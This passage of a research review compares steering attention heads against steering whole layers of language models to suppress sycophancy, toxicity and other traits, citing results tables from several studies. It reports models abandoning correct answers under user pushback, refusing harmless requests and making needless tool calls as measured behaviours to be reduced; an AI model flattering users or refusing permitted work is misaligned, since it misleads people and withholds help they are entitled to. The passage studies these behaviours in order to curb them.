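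The resulting multipliers are large. In Mistral 7B, LocUS multiplied the head vectors by 24 for toxicity and by 105 for sycophancy. In DeepSeek 7B, it steered against sycophancy with only 660 numbers and a multiplier of 96. This lowered the sycophancy score from 57.0 to 14.9 but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.7 to 20.4.

A vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. A short vector can have a larger effect than a long one if later layers are more sensitive to its direction. Because the altered activations feed into the computation at later layers and later tokens, an offset to three heads can change the whole answer, including parts unrelated to the behaviour.

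## Do heads or whole layers suppress a behaviour more strongly?

Two direct comparisons from 2026 favour heads. In one, steering heads reduced sycophancy in two small models, while steering the residual stream did little to reduce it. In the other, a new head-level method beat whole-layer steering in eight of nine tests, but two older head-level methods did no better than whole-layer steering overall. Steering whole layers mostly worked better in two other studies, published in October 2026. The outcome seems to depend at least as much on how researchers choose the heads, the vector and the strength as on whether they steer heads or layers.

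### Abandoning a correct answer

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares steering at three places in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The model answers a question from TruthfulQA, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. GPT-4o grades both answers, and the sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

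For each place, the researchers trained probes to distinguish dialogues in which the model gives way from those in which it doesn't, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. They compared these with random vectors and with a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not agree blindly with the user.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
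| System prompt | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Random vectors in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random vectors in MLP blocks | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering heads halved the sycophancy rate in Llama. Steering the residual stream lowered it by 7.5 points, but adding random vectors to the heads lowered it by 9, so the residual-stream drop may come simply from disturbing the model rather than from the steering direction. The paper doesn't report a result for random vectors in the residual stream, which would help show whether it does.

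The result is much weaker for Gemma than for Llama. The percentages seem to come from a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with its heads steered, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama's drop from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84 is hard to attribute to chance.

Steering Gemma's heads also raised its accuracy after the challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 percent, while steering the residual stream raised it to 46.9 percent. On the same assumption about the test set, steering heads produced 18 more correct answers. About 10 of these came from correcting a wrong first answer and 8 from keeping a right one, so the improvement is useful but not all of it is a reduction in sycophancy.

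A smaller experiment in the same paper casts some doubt on the Llama result, which was the more convincing one in the main test. The researchers reused the best number of heads and the best strength on a different split of TruthfulQA, with another model as the judge. Llama's accuracy after the challenge rose only from 36.0 to 39.6 percent, compared with 37.2 to 49.3 percent in the main test. Gemma's rose from 36.0 to 45.7 percent. (The paper labels the figures for the second split as sycophancy rates, but they make sense only as accuracies.)

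The researchers also applied the head-level settings to two other sets of questions. On MMLU, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0 to 44.4 percent in Gemma and from 63.9 to 58.8 percent in Llama, where the system prompt did about as well, at 58.3 percent. On ARC, a test of school science, the rate fell from 52.4 to 51.5 percent in Gemma and from 53.4 to 46.7 percent in Llama. These tests didn't include steering the residual stream, so the paper shows an advantage of heads over layers only on TruthfulQA.

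### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

Steering the residual stream failed in Gemma even though a probe at layer 15 distinguished the two kinds of dialogue with 99.6 percent accuracy. The stream contains everything that earlier heads and MLP blocks have added, and training fits the probe to whatever information best separates the examples, whether or not later layers use that information to produce the answer.

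Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first records whether the text contains an apology, and is 1 when the model gives way and −1 when it doesn't. The second affects whether the model will change its answer. It averages 3 when the model gives way and 1 when it doesn't, but varies a lot. A probe would rely almost entirely on the first number, so its weight vector would be close to (1, 0). Subtracting this vector would change the first number but leave the second almost unchanged.

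Something like this may have happened in Gemma. In the paper's example, the sycophantic reply opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", while the other reply politely disagrees. If the probe uses activations from after the reply has begun, it can detect the apology without detecting what caused it.

The steering vectors for the heads also came from probes, so we still need a reason why they worked better. The researchers suggest that the chosen heads move information from the user's objection into the tokens of the answer, and that steering them interrupts this transfer. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the objection and the apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes attended more evenly to the whole dialogue. This fits the explanation, but attention patterns alone don't show what causes the answer to change.

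Probes on heads can fail in the same way. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tried to make Qwen3 8B end its answers with a fixed sentence. They trained probes to distinguish prompts with this instruction from prompts without it, and the probes on 650 of the model's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. Yet steering 48 of these heads never produced the sentence. The probes may have detected only the words of the instruction, which were probably available to most heads.

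### Many heads against a single layer

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares heads and layers unevenly. The researchers steered the residual stream at one layer at a time, but for heads they searched over both the steering strength and the number of heads. The chosen heads could therefore span several layers, while the residual-stream vector acted at only one. The paper doesn't state how many heads the best settings used, so we can't tell how large this difference was.

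The researchers tried steering several layers at once only for MLP blocks. In Llama, accuracy after the challenge was 37.2 percent without steering, 41.5 percent with one layer steered, 38.4 percent with two and 36.0 percent with four. They kept the strength per layer the same as they added layers, so steering four layers made a much larger total change. Accuracy may have fallen because this total was too large, in which case a gentler change at each of the four layers might have worked.

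The steering vector was also a probe's weights, whereas whole-layer steering normally uses a difference of means. Li and colleagues had found that a difference of means worked better than probe weights for steering heads. The residual-stream result is therefore evidence against only one version of whole-layer steering, and developers would be more likely to use another.

### Nine tests of LocUS

Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS, their method of choosing attention heads by the words those heads promote, with a stronger form of whole-layer steering that adds a difference of means at every layer. They also included heads chosen with probes, as in Inference-Time Intervention, and the Style Modulation Heads that Izawa and colleagues found.

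The experiments covered three tasks on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For toxicity, a classifier measured the share of answers that were toxic. For sentiment, the models continued the first few words of film reviews, and another classifier measured the share of positive continuations, which the steering was supposed to reduce. For sycophancy, a system prompt told the model to flatter, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Lower numbers are better on all three tasks.

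| Task and model | Unsteered | Whole layers | Probe-chosen heads | Style Modulation Heads | LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity, Llama | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment, Mistral | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 0.7 |
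| Sentiment, Llama | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

LocUS beat whole layers in all eight tests other than sycophancy in Llama. Among the older methods, probe-chosen heads beat whole layers in four of those eight tests and Style Modulation Heads in only one. Both older methods also beat whole layers on sycophancy in Llama, but no method had a real effect there, so small differences mean little. Steering heads is therefore not an advantage in itself, and steering the wrong heads can be worse than doing nothing, as with toxicity in DeepSeek.

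Style Modulation Heads may have performed poorly partly because the method steers only a few heads in one layer. Tallini and colleagues also took the steering strengths from the range in the original paper, which may have been too low for these models and tasks.

### Where the advantage of LocUS comes from

LocUS selects heads and restricts the steering vector to word directions. Tallini and colleagues tested these two changes separately. The last column below shows in how many of the nine tests each version beat ordinary whole-layer steering.

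| Where it steers | Restricted to word directions | Tests won |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | no | 9 |
| Selected heads (LocUS) | yes | 8 |
| Every layer | yes | 7 |
| Every head | yes | 5 |

Choosing heads was enough to win all nine tests, although the margin for sycophancy in Llama was only 0.3 points. When Tallini and colleagues restricted the vector but still steered every layer, toxicity fell to 1.0 percent in Mistral and 2.0 percent in DeepSeek, both lower than with the full LocUS method. These results, along with those for sentiment, suggest that the restriction can help without head selection, although Tallini and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. So, for a behaviour that depends on particular words, a better vector may remove most of the difference between layers and heads.

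For sycophancy, by contrast, the restricted whole-layer vector lowered DeepSeek's score only from 57.0 to 55.9, while an unrestricted vector in 33 selected heads lowered it to 31.5. Adding the restriction to those heads lowered it further, to 14.9. Head selection seems to have been essential in DeepSeek, but in Mistral the same three versions scored 61.8, 59.3 and 52.0, so selecting heads made only a small difference by itself.

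### How much of it is simply stronger steering?

LocUS achieved its most impressive result for sycophancy, in DeepSeek, at the cost of nearly doubling the model's perplexity, from 10.7 to 20.4. Whole-layer steering lowered the score only to 41.5, but with a perplexity of 11.4. We can't tell from this how the two would compare if both were allowed to do the same damage. (Izawa and colleagues found that steering a few heads preserves coherence better than steering the residual stream, which is a separate question from how much of the behaviour goes away.)

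The rule for choosing the steering strength probably favoured LocUS. Tallini and colleagues chose the strength that performed best on validation data, as long as perplexity no more than doubled and MMLU accuracy stayed at or above 99 percent of its original value. This allows a lot of damage to fluency but very little to knowledge. As they increased the strength, whole-layer steering mostly lost MMLU accuracy, whereas LocUS mostly lost fluency, so whole-layer steering would tend to reach its limit sooner. A stricter limit on perplexity would have required lower strengths for LocUS.

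One of the nine tests, toxicity in Mistral, avoids this problem because both methods raised perplexity from 7.2 to 8.2. LocUS still did better, with 2.0 percent of answers toxic compared with 6.0 percent for the other method, and its MMLU score was slightly higher. This is good evidence for LocUS on toxicity, but there is no equally well-matched comparison for sycophancy.

Tallini and colleagues repeated the toxicity test using Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, instead of the models' own answers to compute the vectors and choose the heads. LocUS lowered toxicity to 3.6 percent in Mistral, 3.3 percent in Llama and 0.3 percent in DeepSeek, while whole-layer steering lowered it to 9.4, 3.7 and 2.6 percent. The advantage of LocUS therefore doesn't depend on computing the vector from text that closely resembles the test, though the advantage was very small in Llama.

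Tallini and colleagues ran the same three tasks on the largest model in any of these comparisons, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model (the base version for sentiment). The perplexity without steering was 5.8.

| Task | Unsteered | Whole layers | LocUS | Perplexity, whole layers | Perplexity, LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 28.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Sentiment | 65.2 | 38.7 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
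| Sycophancy | 75.8 | 58.2 | 54.4 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

LocUS did better in all three tests, but its lead on sycophancy was only 3.8 points. Whole-layer steering used a strength of 4 in that test, the highest value the researchers tried. Perplexity had hardly changed and MMLU accuracy hadn't changed at all, so a higher strength would probably have stayed within the limits and might have closed the gap. This test therefore doesn't show that heads are better for suppressing sycophancy in large models.

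### Cases in which whole layers win

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the same Gemma and Llama models as the January study, along with Qwen3 4B. In its similar sycophancy test, the user disputes a correct answer or gives a false hint. The score is how often the model avoids following the false belief, so higher is better. The paper compares two forms of whole-layer steering, using the difference of means and the main direction of variation, with SADI-Head, which selects heads from contrasting examples and scales their outputs according to the current input.

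| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| Whole layer, difference of means | 45.7% | 27.2% | 47.6% |
| Whole layer, main direction | 43.3% | 27.8% | 46.3% |
| Selected heads (SADI-Head) | 42.1% | 25.9% | 45.1% |

Both whole-layer methods beat the selected heads in all three models, although none of the methods helped Llama. The differences are small. The figures are consistent with roughly 160 questions per model, so the difference of means' 3.6-point lead in Qwen is about six answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the January study, in which heads were clearly better in Llama. The results may differ because one study changed the heads by adding a fixed vector and the other by scaling their existing outputs.

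He and colleagues also tested two other undesired behaviours, refusing harmless requests and calling tools unnecessarily. In seven of the nine combinations of model and behaviour, the difference of means suppressed the behaviour more than steering the selected heads did. One exception was refusals in Gemma, where steering heads raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 63.4 to 69.1 percent, while the difference of means lowered it to 61.1 percent.

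The other exception was tool use in Llama, where the unsteered model called a tool every time it didn't need one. Steering heads cut this to 5.8 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for the whole-layer difference of means. But accuracy in deciding when to use a tool fell from 63.2 to 41.1 percent with heads, apparently because steering them suppressed necessary calls too, while it rose to 70.0 percent with the difference of means. A developer would therefore choose the whole-layer vector, despite its weaker suppression.

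The best method for sycophancy in the study was neither of these. HeadEdit, which takes its name from the output matrix and not from attention heads, changes the whole vector just before the model converts it into token scores. It finds a few directions V from pairs of good and bad answers and computes

new h = h − αVVᵀh

The term VVᵀh is the part of h that lies along those directions. An α of 1 removes this part, and a larger α reverses it. The intervention raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy to 47.1 percent in Qwen, 31.5 percent in Gemma and 51.8 percent in Llama. Intervening on the full vector can therefore reduce sycophancy even after the last attention head has run. The researchers who reported these results also designed the method, so an independent test would be useful.

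Cai and colleagues found a much larger advantage for whole layers, though their tests mostly involved producing a format rather than suppressing a behaviour. They computed vectors from questions with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, and tested whether steering could replace the instruction. An answer counted as a success only if it followed the instruction, made sense and addressed the question. In Qwen3 8B, each of four kinds of whole-layer vector succeeded between 38.0 and 39.3 percent of the time, averaged over five instructions. Steering 48 heads chosen with probes succeeded 3.2 percent of the time, the same as no steering. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were similar.

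One of the five instructions, to avoid commas, involves suppression. The four whole-layer vectors succeeded on 50.0 to 63.5 percent of questions in Gemma, compared with 1.0 percent for heads. In Qwen, they succeeded on 21.0 to 31.0 percent, compared with none for heads.

The method of choosing heads failed in this experiment, so the apparent win for whole layers isn't decisive. For each instruction, between 643 and 745 of Qwen's heads had perfect probe accuracy, so the choice of 48 depended on how the software broke ties. The probe ranking was useless for this task, and a better ranking might have found heads that worked. Heads did better on another task in the same study, in which Gemma had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for more information or decline. Steering heads raised its success rate from 38.7 to 44.8 percent, matching the best of four kinds of whole-layer vector. A fifth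 kind, taken from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to split activations into simpler features), reached 46.3 percent.

### What a fair comparison has to match

To tell whether heads or layers are the better place to steer, researchers would have to keep everything else as equal as possible, and total strength is the hardest thing to match. Tallini and colleagues matched the total length of the added vectors only when both methods used the same nominal strength. They then chose the best strength for each method separately, so the total lengths often differ in the final results.

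The total length of the added vectors is also a poor guide to the size of their effect. In the test with Jigsaw comments, the best strength for Mistral was 4 for whole layers and 0.5 for LocUS, so LocUS added an eighth of the total length. Yet LocUS reduced toxicity more, with a similar rise in perplexity (to 8.3, compared with 8.7 for whole layers). The model was evidently far more sensitive to the vectors in the selected heads.

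It may be better to match the change in the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering moves the probabilities of the possible next tokens:

KL = sum over tokens of p′ × log(p′ / p)

where p is a token's original probability and p′ its probability after steering. If steering changes two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. A researcher could increase the strength of both methods until they reached the same divergence on ordinary text, then compare how much sycophancy remained. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies this idea to a program that moves around a grid, setting the strength of each intervention so that the probabilities of the program's actions shift by the same amount. None of the comparisons of heads and layers above does this.

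The number of sites matters as well. In *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) compared intervening on one layer of the residual stream in Qwen2.5 3B with intervening on 16 heads. The two interventions were the same size, because the model's residual stream is 16 times as wide as one head's output. They chose the best layer and the best 16 heads on separate calibration data. The model had to share personal details that a user permitted and withhold the others. Each row below is a different privacy policy. The overall error is √(R² + S²), where R is the rate of wrongly refusing and S is the rate of wrongly sharing.

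| Details the user permits | Overall error, one layer | Overall error, 16 heads | Wrongly shared, one layer | Wrongly shared, 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 66.4 | 50.5 | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| Contact details | 75.6 | 55.5 | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Health details | 55.2 | 47.5 | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| Preferences | 29.9 | 22.1 | 12.6% | 9.0% |

Steering 16 heads gave a lower overall error than steering a single layer under all four policies, but the single layer was better at suppressing the sharing of private details under the strictest policy. The heads may have had an advantage because they could be in different layers and so act at several depths. Both interventions may also have been far from their best. Under the strictest policy, the full head-level method, which used 20 heads, had an overall error of only 6.8, compared with 50.5 for the 16 heads.

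Researchers should also put the same effort into tuning each method, because a wider search is more likely to find both a good setting and one that only looks good by chance. Suppose a model abandons 40 percent of its correct answers whatever the setting, and each test uses 86 answers. If the results for different settings varied independently, the best of 30 settings would typically show a rate of about 29 percent. Choosing the setting on different questions from those used in the final test removes this bias, but a wider search would still give one method a better chance of a setting that really works.

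None of the comparisons tuned every method equally. In the January study of sycophancy, the researchers varied the number of heads as well as the strength, which gave the head-level method more room for tuning. Tallini and colleagues tried ten strengths for whole layers and for LocUS, but six for probe-chosen heads. Cai and colleagues tried 15 combinations of layer and strength for each whole-layer vector, but kept the number of heads at 48. They also chose the settings for the instruction tests using the same 200 questions as in the final results, though a gap of 35 percentage points is much too large for that to explain.

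## Which does more damage to the rest of the model's output?

Steering that makes a model flatter less can also make its text incoherent, cause it to lose abilities such as arithmetic, or change its other behaviours, such as the political views it expresses. In the most direct comparison of coherence, steering three heads did less damage than steering whole layers whenever the aim was to suppress a trait. The evidence on lost abilities is weaker, and the main study of changes in other behaviours doesn't test steering heads.

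These side effects generally grow with the steering strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring language quality, ability and safety as well as the intended effect. Every activation-steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also had worse side effects. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, a method that learns vectors for all layers raised the score for expressing a concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. The study tested adding concepts instead of suppressing behaviours, and none of the methods steers whole attention heads.

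### Incoherent text

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream can quickly make a model's output incoherent. Izawa and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humour vector. Without steering, the answer scored 78 out of 100 for coherence. At strength 1 it scored 46, and at strength 2 it scored 2 and consisted largely of the word "like". The humour score also fell, from 91 to 69, so beyond some point more steering doesn't produce more of the trait.

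Adding an unusual trait made the text collapse earlier and more steeply than subtracting one. Results from adding traits may therefore not apply to suppressing them, so the two are best counted separately.

Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B: the residual stream after the MLP block, the residual stream after the attention sub-layer, the attention sub-layer's output, the three Style Modulation Heads, and those heads plus one or two others that work against the trait. For each of six traits, they either told the model to behave neutrally and added the trait's vector, or told it to show the trait and subtracted the vector.

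They tried 11 to 13 strengths at each place and plotted trait control against coherence. Their score averages the best trait control available at each coherence level, from 80 up to the highest level that every place can reach. Suppose that upper limit is 95, and one strength gives a control of 90 at a coherence of 85 while another gives 60 at 95. The best available control is 90 for coherence between 80 and 85, and 60 between 85 and 95, so the score is (5 × 90 + 10 × 60) / 15 = 70. The score compares the methods at the same level of damage, so their steering strengths don't have to be matched.

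The three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Across the two models, they scored highest in all 12 suppression conditions, although they tied with the attention output for malice in Qwen, and in 8 of 12 amplification conditions. In Llama, the residual stream after attention scored higher than the heads for amplifying malice, sycophancy and fabrication. For fabrication, it scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

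A more cautious version of the score, which uses the lower edge of each curve, gives the following results for suppression. Higher scores are better, and the last column averages all six traits in both models.

| Place | Qwen: malice | Qwen: sycophancy | Qwen: fabrication | Llama: malice | Llama: sycophancy | Llama: fabrication | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after MLP | 98.6 | 73.2 | 33.6 | 42.5 | 42.2 | 13.7 | 60.4 |
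| Stream after attention | 97.6 | 83.8 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 71.2 |
| Attention output | 99.9 | 80.6 | 37.1 | 84.7 | 58.2 | 47.2 | 73.3 |
| Three heads | 100.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Heads plus opposing heads | 99.8 | 89.9 | 46.0 | 9.4 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 69.0 |

Targeting the three heads also gave the best result in every suppression test on this version. The advantage for sycophancy was much larger in Llama than in Qwen. Including the opposing heads usually made the results worse, although Izawa and colleagues had expected these heads might help keep the text coherent. So the benefit depends on choosing the right heads, because one or two wrong ones can remove it.

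The comparison probably favours heads somewhat. All five interventions used the layer where steering the attention output worked best, which may not be the best layer for steering the residual stream. Earlier work on persona vectors recommended layer 16 for every trait in Llama, but the comparison used layer 14. For fabrication in Qwen, it used layer 19 instead of the recommended layer 16. Whole-layer steering might have done better at the recommended layers.

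The judge's coherence scores are another weakness. Three people compared 60 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 92 percent of the time, but each pair contained one answer that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. This shows that the judge can recognise a collapse in coherence, but not that it can distinguish an answer that deserves 82 from one that deserves 92. The comparison depends on differences in that range. The scores are even harder to interpret for fabrication, because the judge's coherence criteria include hallucinations.

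Other studies mostly agree that whole-layer steering can damage text, but they report less about the effects of steering heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that steering the residual stream or MLP blocks often lowered the quality of the answers, one of which began "Einstein, but Einstein...". It supports this with examples and changes in accuracy, but gives no coherence scores for the different steering locations. By contrast, Tallini and colleagues found that their head-level method mostly reduced fluency, while whole-layer steering mostly reduced knowledge.

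Targeting individual neurons may also do less damage than steering whole layers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares the two as ways to reduce refusals in 16 models, including one with 72 billion parameters. Above half of the maximum strength, whole-layer steering made the text much worse, whereas the neuron method kept average quality above 0.97 out of 1 at every strength in eight chat models. However, the quality score only detects repetition, and the same nominal strength may mean a smaller change for the neuron method. In two of the models, whole-layer steering garbled the text so badly that a keyword classifier counted it as refusals, so refusals seemed to increase.

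Steering damages some models less. When Izawa and colleagues steered attention outputs and individual heads in Gemma 3 12B until the trait reached its maximum, coherence didn't drop. They didn't repeat the five-place comparison in this model, so we don't know whether choosing heads would help there.

### Does the residual stream mix in unrelated content?

Izawa and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from unrelated information in the residual stream. By layer 20, earlier layers have added information about facts, places and times. A steering vector computed there may include some of this information, and steering would amplify it along with the trait.

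Let s be the part of the steering vector that represents the trait and u the unrelated part:

v = s + u

h − αv = h − αs − αu

Suppose s = (2, 0, 0) and u = (0, 0.3, −0.2). At a strength of 1, subtracting v changes the two unrelated numbers by only 0.3 and 0.2. At a strength of 5, it changes them by 1.5 and 1, which may be enough to disrupt the computation in later layers.

A difference of means cancels most of what is in the residual stream, so any unrelated content in the vector must come from chance differences in a limited sample or from features that tend to occur with the trait. Steering a head with a fixed vector is equivalent to steering the residual stream after attention, so the hypothesis has to be about the vector rather than where it is added.

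The five-place comparison partly tests this hypothesis. Steering the attention output and steering the stream just after attention differ only in the vector, and only the stream's vector includes content from earlier layers. If that content were the main problem, the attention-output vector should do clearly better. It did better in 7 of the 12 suppression tests (five of six in Llama, two of six in Qwen), and its average was only 2.1 points higher. Steering three heads instead of the whole attention output raised the average by another 16.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the other heads in the same layer rather than content from earlier layers. Those heads may also contribute unrelated content, so this result narrows the hypothesis without refuting it.

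Computing the vector from more examples would help show why whole-layer steering does damage. Izawa and colleagues used 200 responses per trait. With 2,000, chance differences should shrink to about a third of their size, and whole-layer steering should do less damage if those differences are the cause. If the damage stays the same, the cause is more likely to be something that accompanies the trait in the examples, and better matched pairs might reduce the damage.

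A researcher could also split the whole-layer vector into the part that the chosen heads write and the remainder, then steer with each at the same length. If the mixing hypothesis is right, steering with the remainder would damage coherence but hardly affect the trait. Converting a head's vector into one that can be added to the residual stream is simple. For audio models, *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) multiplies each head's difference vector by the head's output matrix and adds the result to the stream after attention.

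The last experiment is to compare the remainder with random vectors of the same length. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) made a similar comparison. Suppressing several sparse-autoencoder features at once caused a failure involving numeric placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs, while random directions that distorted the residual stream to the same degree caused it in 6 of 2,400. On a recipe prompt, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. The damage here depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. This fits the mixing hypothesis, but also the simpler idea that later layers are especially sensitive to some directions, whether or not those directions contain unrelated content.

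### Lost ability

Tests of ability can miss a collapse in the text, as they did in the experiments by Izawa and colleagues, where MMLU scores barely changed. Suppose steering raises the chance of a badly wrong token from 0.1 to 1 percent. A one-letter answer would still be fine 99 percent of the time. But the chance that a 200-token answer contains no such token would fall from about 82 to 13 percent, and one bad token can lead to more. The researchers also took the most likely token for MMLU but sampled tokens for the free text, which sometimes selects unlikely ones.

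Scores declined on IFEval, a test of instruction following that requires longer answers, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths. A muddled answer can still pass IFEval because the test checks rules that a program can verify, such as whether an answer has the required length.

When Izawa and colleagues suppressed traits, steering the three heads preserved MMLU, perplexity and IFEval better than the other interventions. When they added malice, sycophancy or fabrication, steering either of the two residual-stream positions sometimes harmed MMLU and IFEval less than steering the heads, although the heads still did better on perplexity. The researchers suggest that harmful answers involve more than style and partly depend on the same computations as reasoning and instruction following. Because these cases involve adding traits, they are weak evidence against using heads for suppression.

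*Don't Lose Focus* offers another explanation of lost ability. An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. *Don't Lose Focus* finds that steering the queries moves attention away from the tokens that matter most for a task, and does so more often at higher steering strengths. A model might then fail at arithmetic because it attends less to the numbers in the question. The proposed remedy removes the part of the steering change that would redirect attention in this way.

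Steering a head could also redirect attention in later layers, since later heads compute their queries from the altered stream. However, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that vectors in the residual stream change refusals mainly through the information that heads move, the MLP blocks and the output layer. Redirected attention may therefore matter less for this kind of steering. One could test this by steering the stream while holding every head's attention weights at their unsteered values. If the model regained the ability it had lost under steering, redirected attention would be the likely cause of the loss.

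Raj measured how much behaviour change is available for a given loss of ability. He did this only for the residual stream, so his results don't show whether heads would do better. For each test, he computed a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A strength is allowed if

lowest lower bound among MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag ≥ −limit

He chose the allowed strength that changed the behaviour most. The behaviour-capability frontier consists of the best choices at limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. He computed it for seven behaviours in four models, adding and subtracting the vector, for a total of 56 cases. He then tested each choice on new questions, measuring both the effect on the behaviour and the loss of ability.

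| Allowed loss | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 steered cases still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

Whether a setting passes the strictest limit depends partly on sample size. Suppose steering switches 5 percent of the answers on a 1,500-question test between correct and incorrect, equally in each direction. The average loss is zero, but the lower bound is about −1.1 points, so the setting fails the 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that uncertainty may explain some of these failures.

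The more serious problem is that the limit protects only the abilities it covers. With the settings chosen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent, and by more at higher strengths. The GSM8K test had just 64 questions per case, and only 14 of the 56 decreases were clear enough to rule out chance individually. Still, the average suggests that multiple-choice tests underestimate the effect on tasks that require several written steps.

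The benchmark by Cai and colleagues does include attention heads, chosen with probes as in Inference-Time Intervention. One of its tasks is to shorten a model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy on 500 math problems. Each entry below gives the change in reasoning length, followed by accuracy.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 50.6% | 0%, 48.4% |
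| Prompt | −41.5%, 77.0% | −29.6%, 47.2% | −38.4%, 43.8% |
| Whole layer, difference of means | −3.2%, 81.8% | −19.3%, 30.6% | −1.0%, 48.4% |
| Whole layer, probe direction | −1.6%, 81.2% | −22.8%, 33.8% | −2.3%, 48.4% |
| Selected heads | +1.5%, 80.0% | +2.1%, 51.8% | −2.1%, 46.0% |

In Llama, whole-layer steering with the difference of means shortened the reasoning by about a fifth but lowered accuracy by 20 points. Steering heads didn't lower accuracy, but it didn't shorten the reasoning either, so this isn't evidence that heads are a less harmful place to steer. The comparison is slightly better in Gemma, because steering heads and steering the whole layer with the probe direction shortened the reasoning by similar amounts. Steering heads lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and steering the whole layer didn't lower it, but the difference is only about 12 problems.

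Another task was to make the models better at recognising unsafe actions by a computer agent. Whole-layer steering with the difference of means raised accuracy in all three models. Steering attention heads left accuracy unchanged in Qwen and lowered it from 34.7 to 33.0 percent in Llama and from 33.8 to 29.3 percent in Gemma. Steering poorly chosen heads can therefore reduce the ability it is meant to improve.

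### Changes in other behaviours

A model can write clearly, keep its test scores and still change in ways the developer didn't want. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measure this spillover, which they call entanglement. An earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2025 as SteeringControl. They used five methods, none of which selects attention heads, to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The aim was to reduce hallucination or bias, or to stop refusals, and they then tested the models on every other behaviour in the benchmark.

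Their measure is the root mean square of the changes on the tests that steering wasn't meant to affect:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.3, the entanglement is √((0.01 + 0.09) / 2), or about 0.22. Improvements count as well as losses, so a high entanglement means the model has changed a lot but not necessarily that it has become worse.

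The changes could be very large. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation, got worse by up to 76 percent. Steering against refusals changed scores for commonsense moral judgement by up to 26 percent. Vectors against hallucination shifted the political opinions that the models agreed with by up to 25 percent towards the right or 28 percent towards the left, depending on the model. These are the extremes among many combinations of model, method and behaviour. The figures are presumably percentage points, since the measure uses absolute changes.

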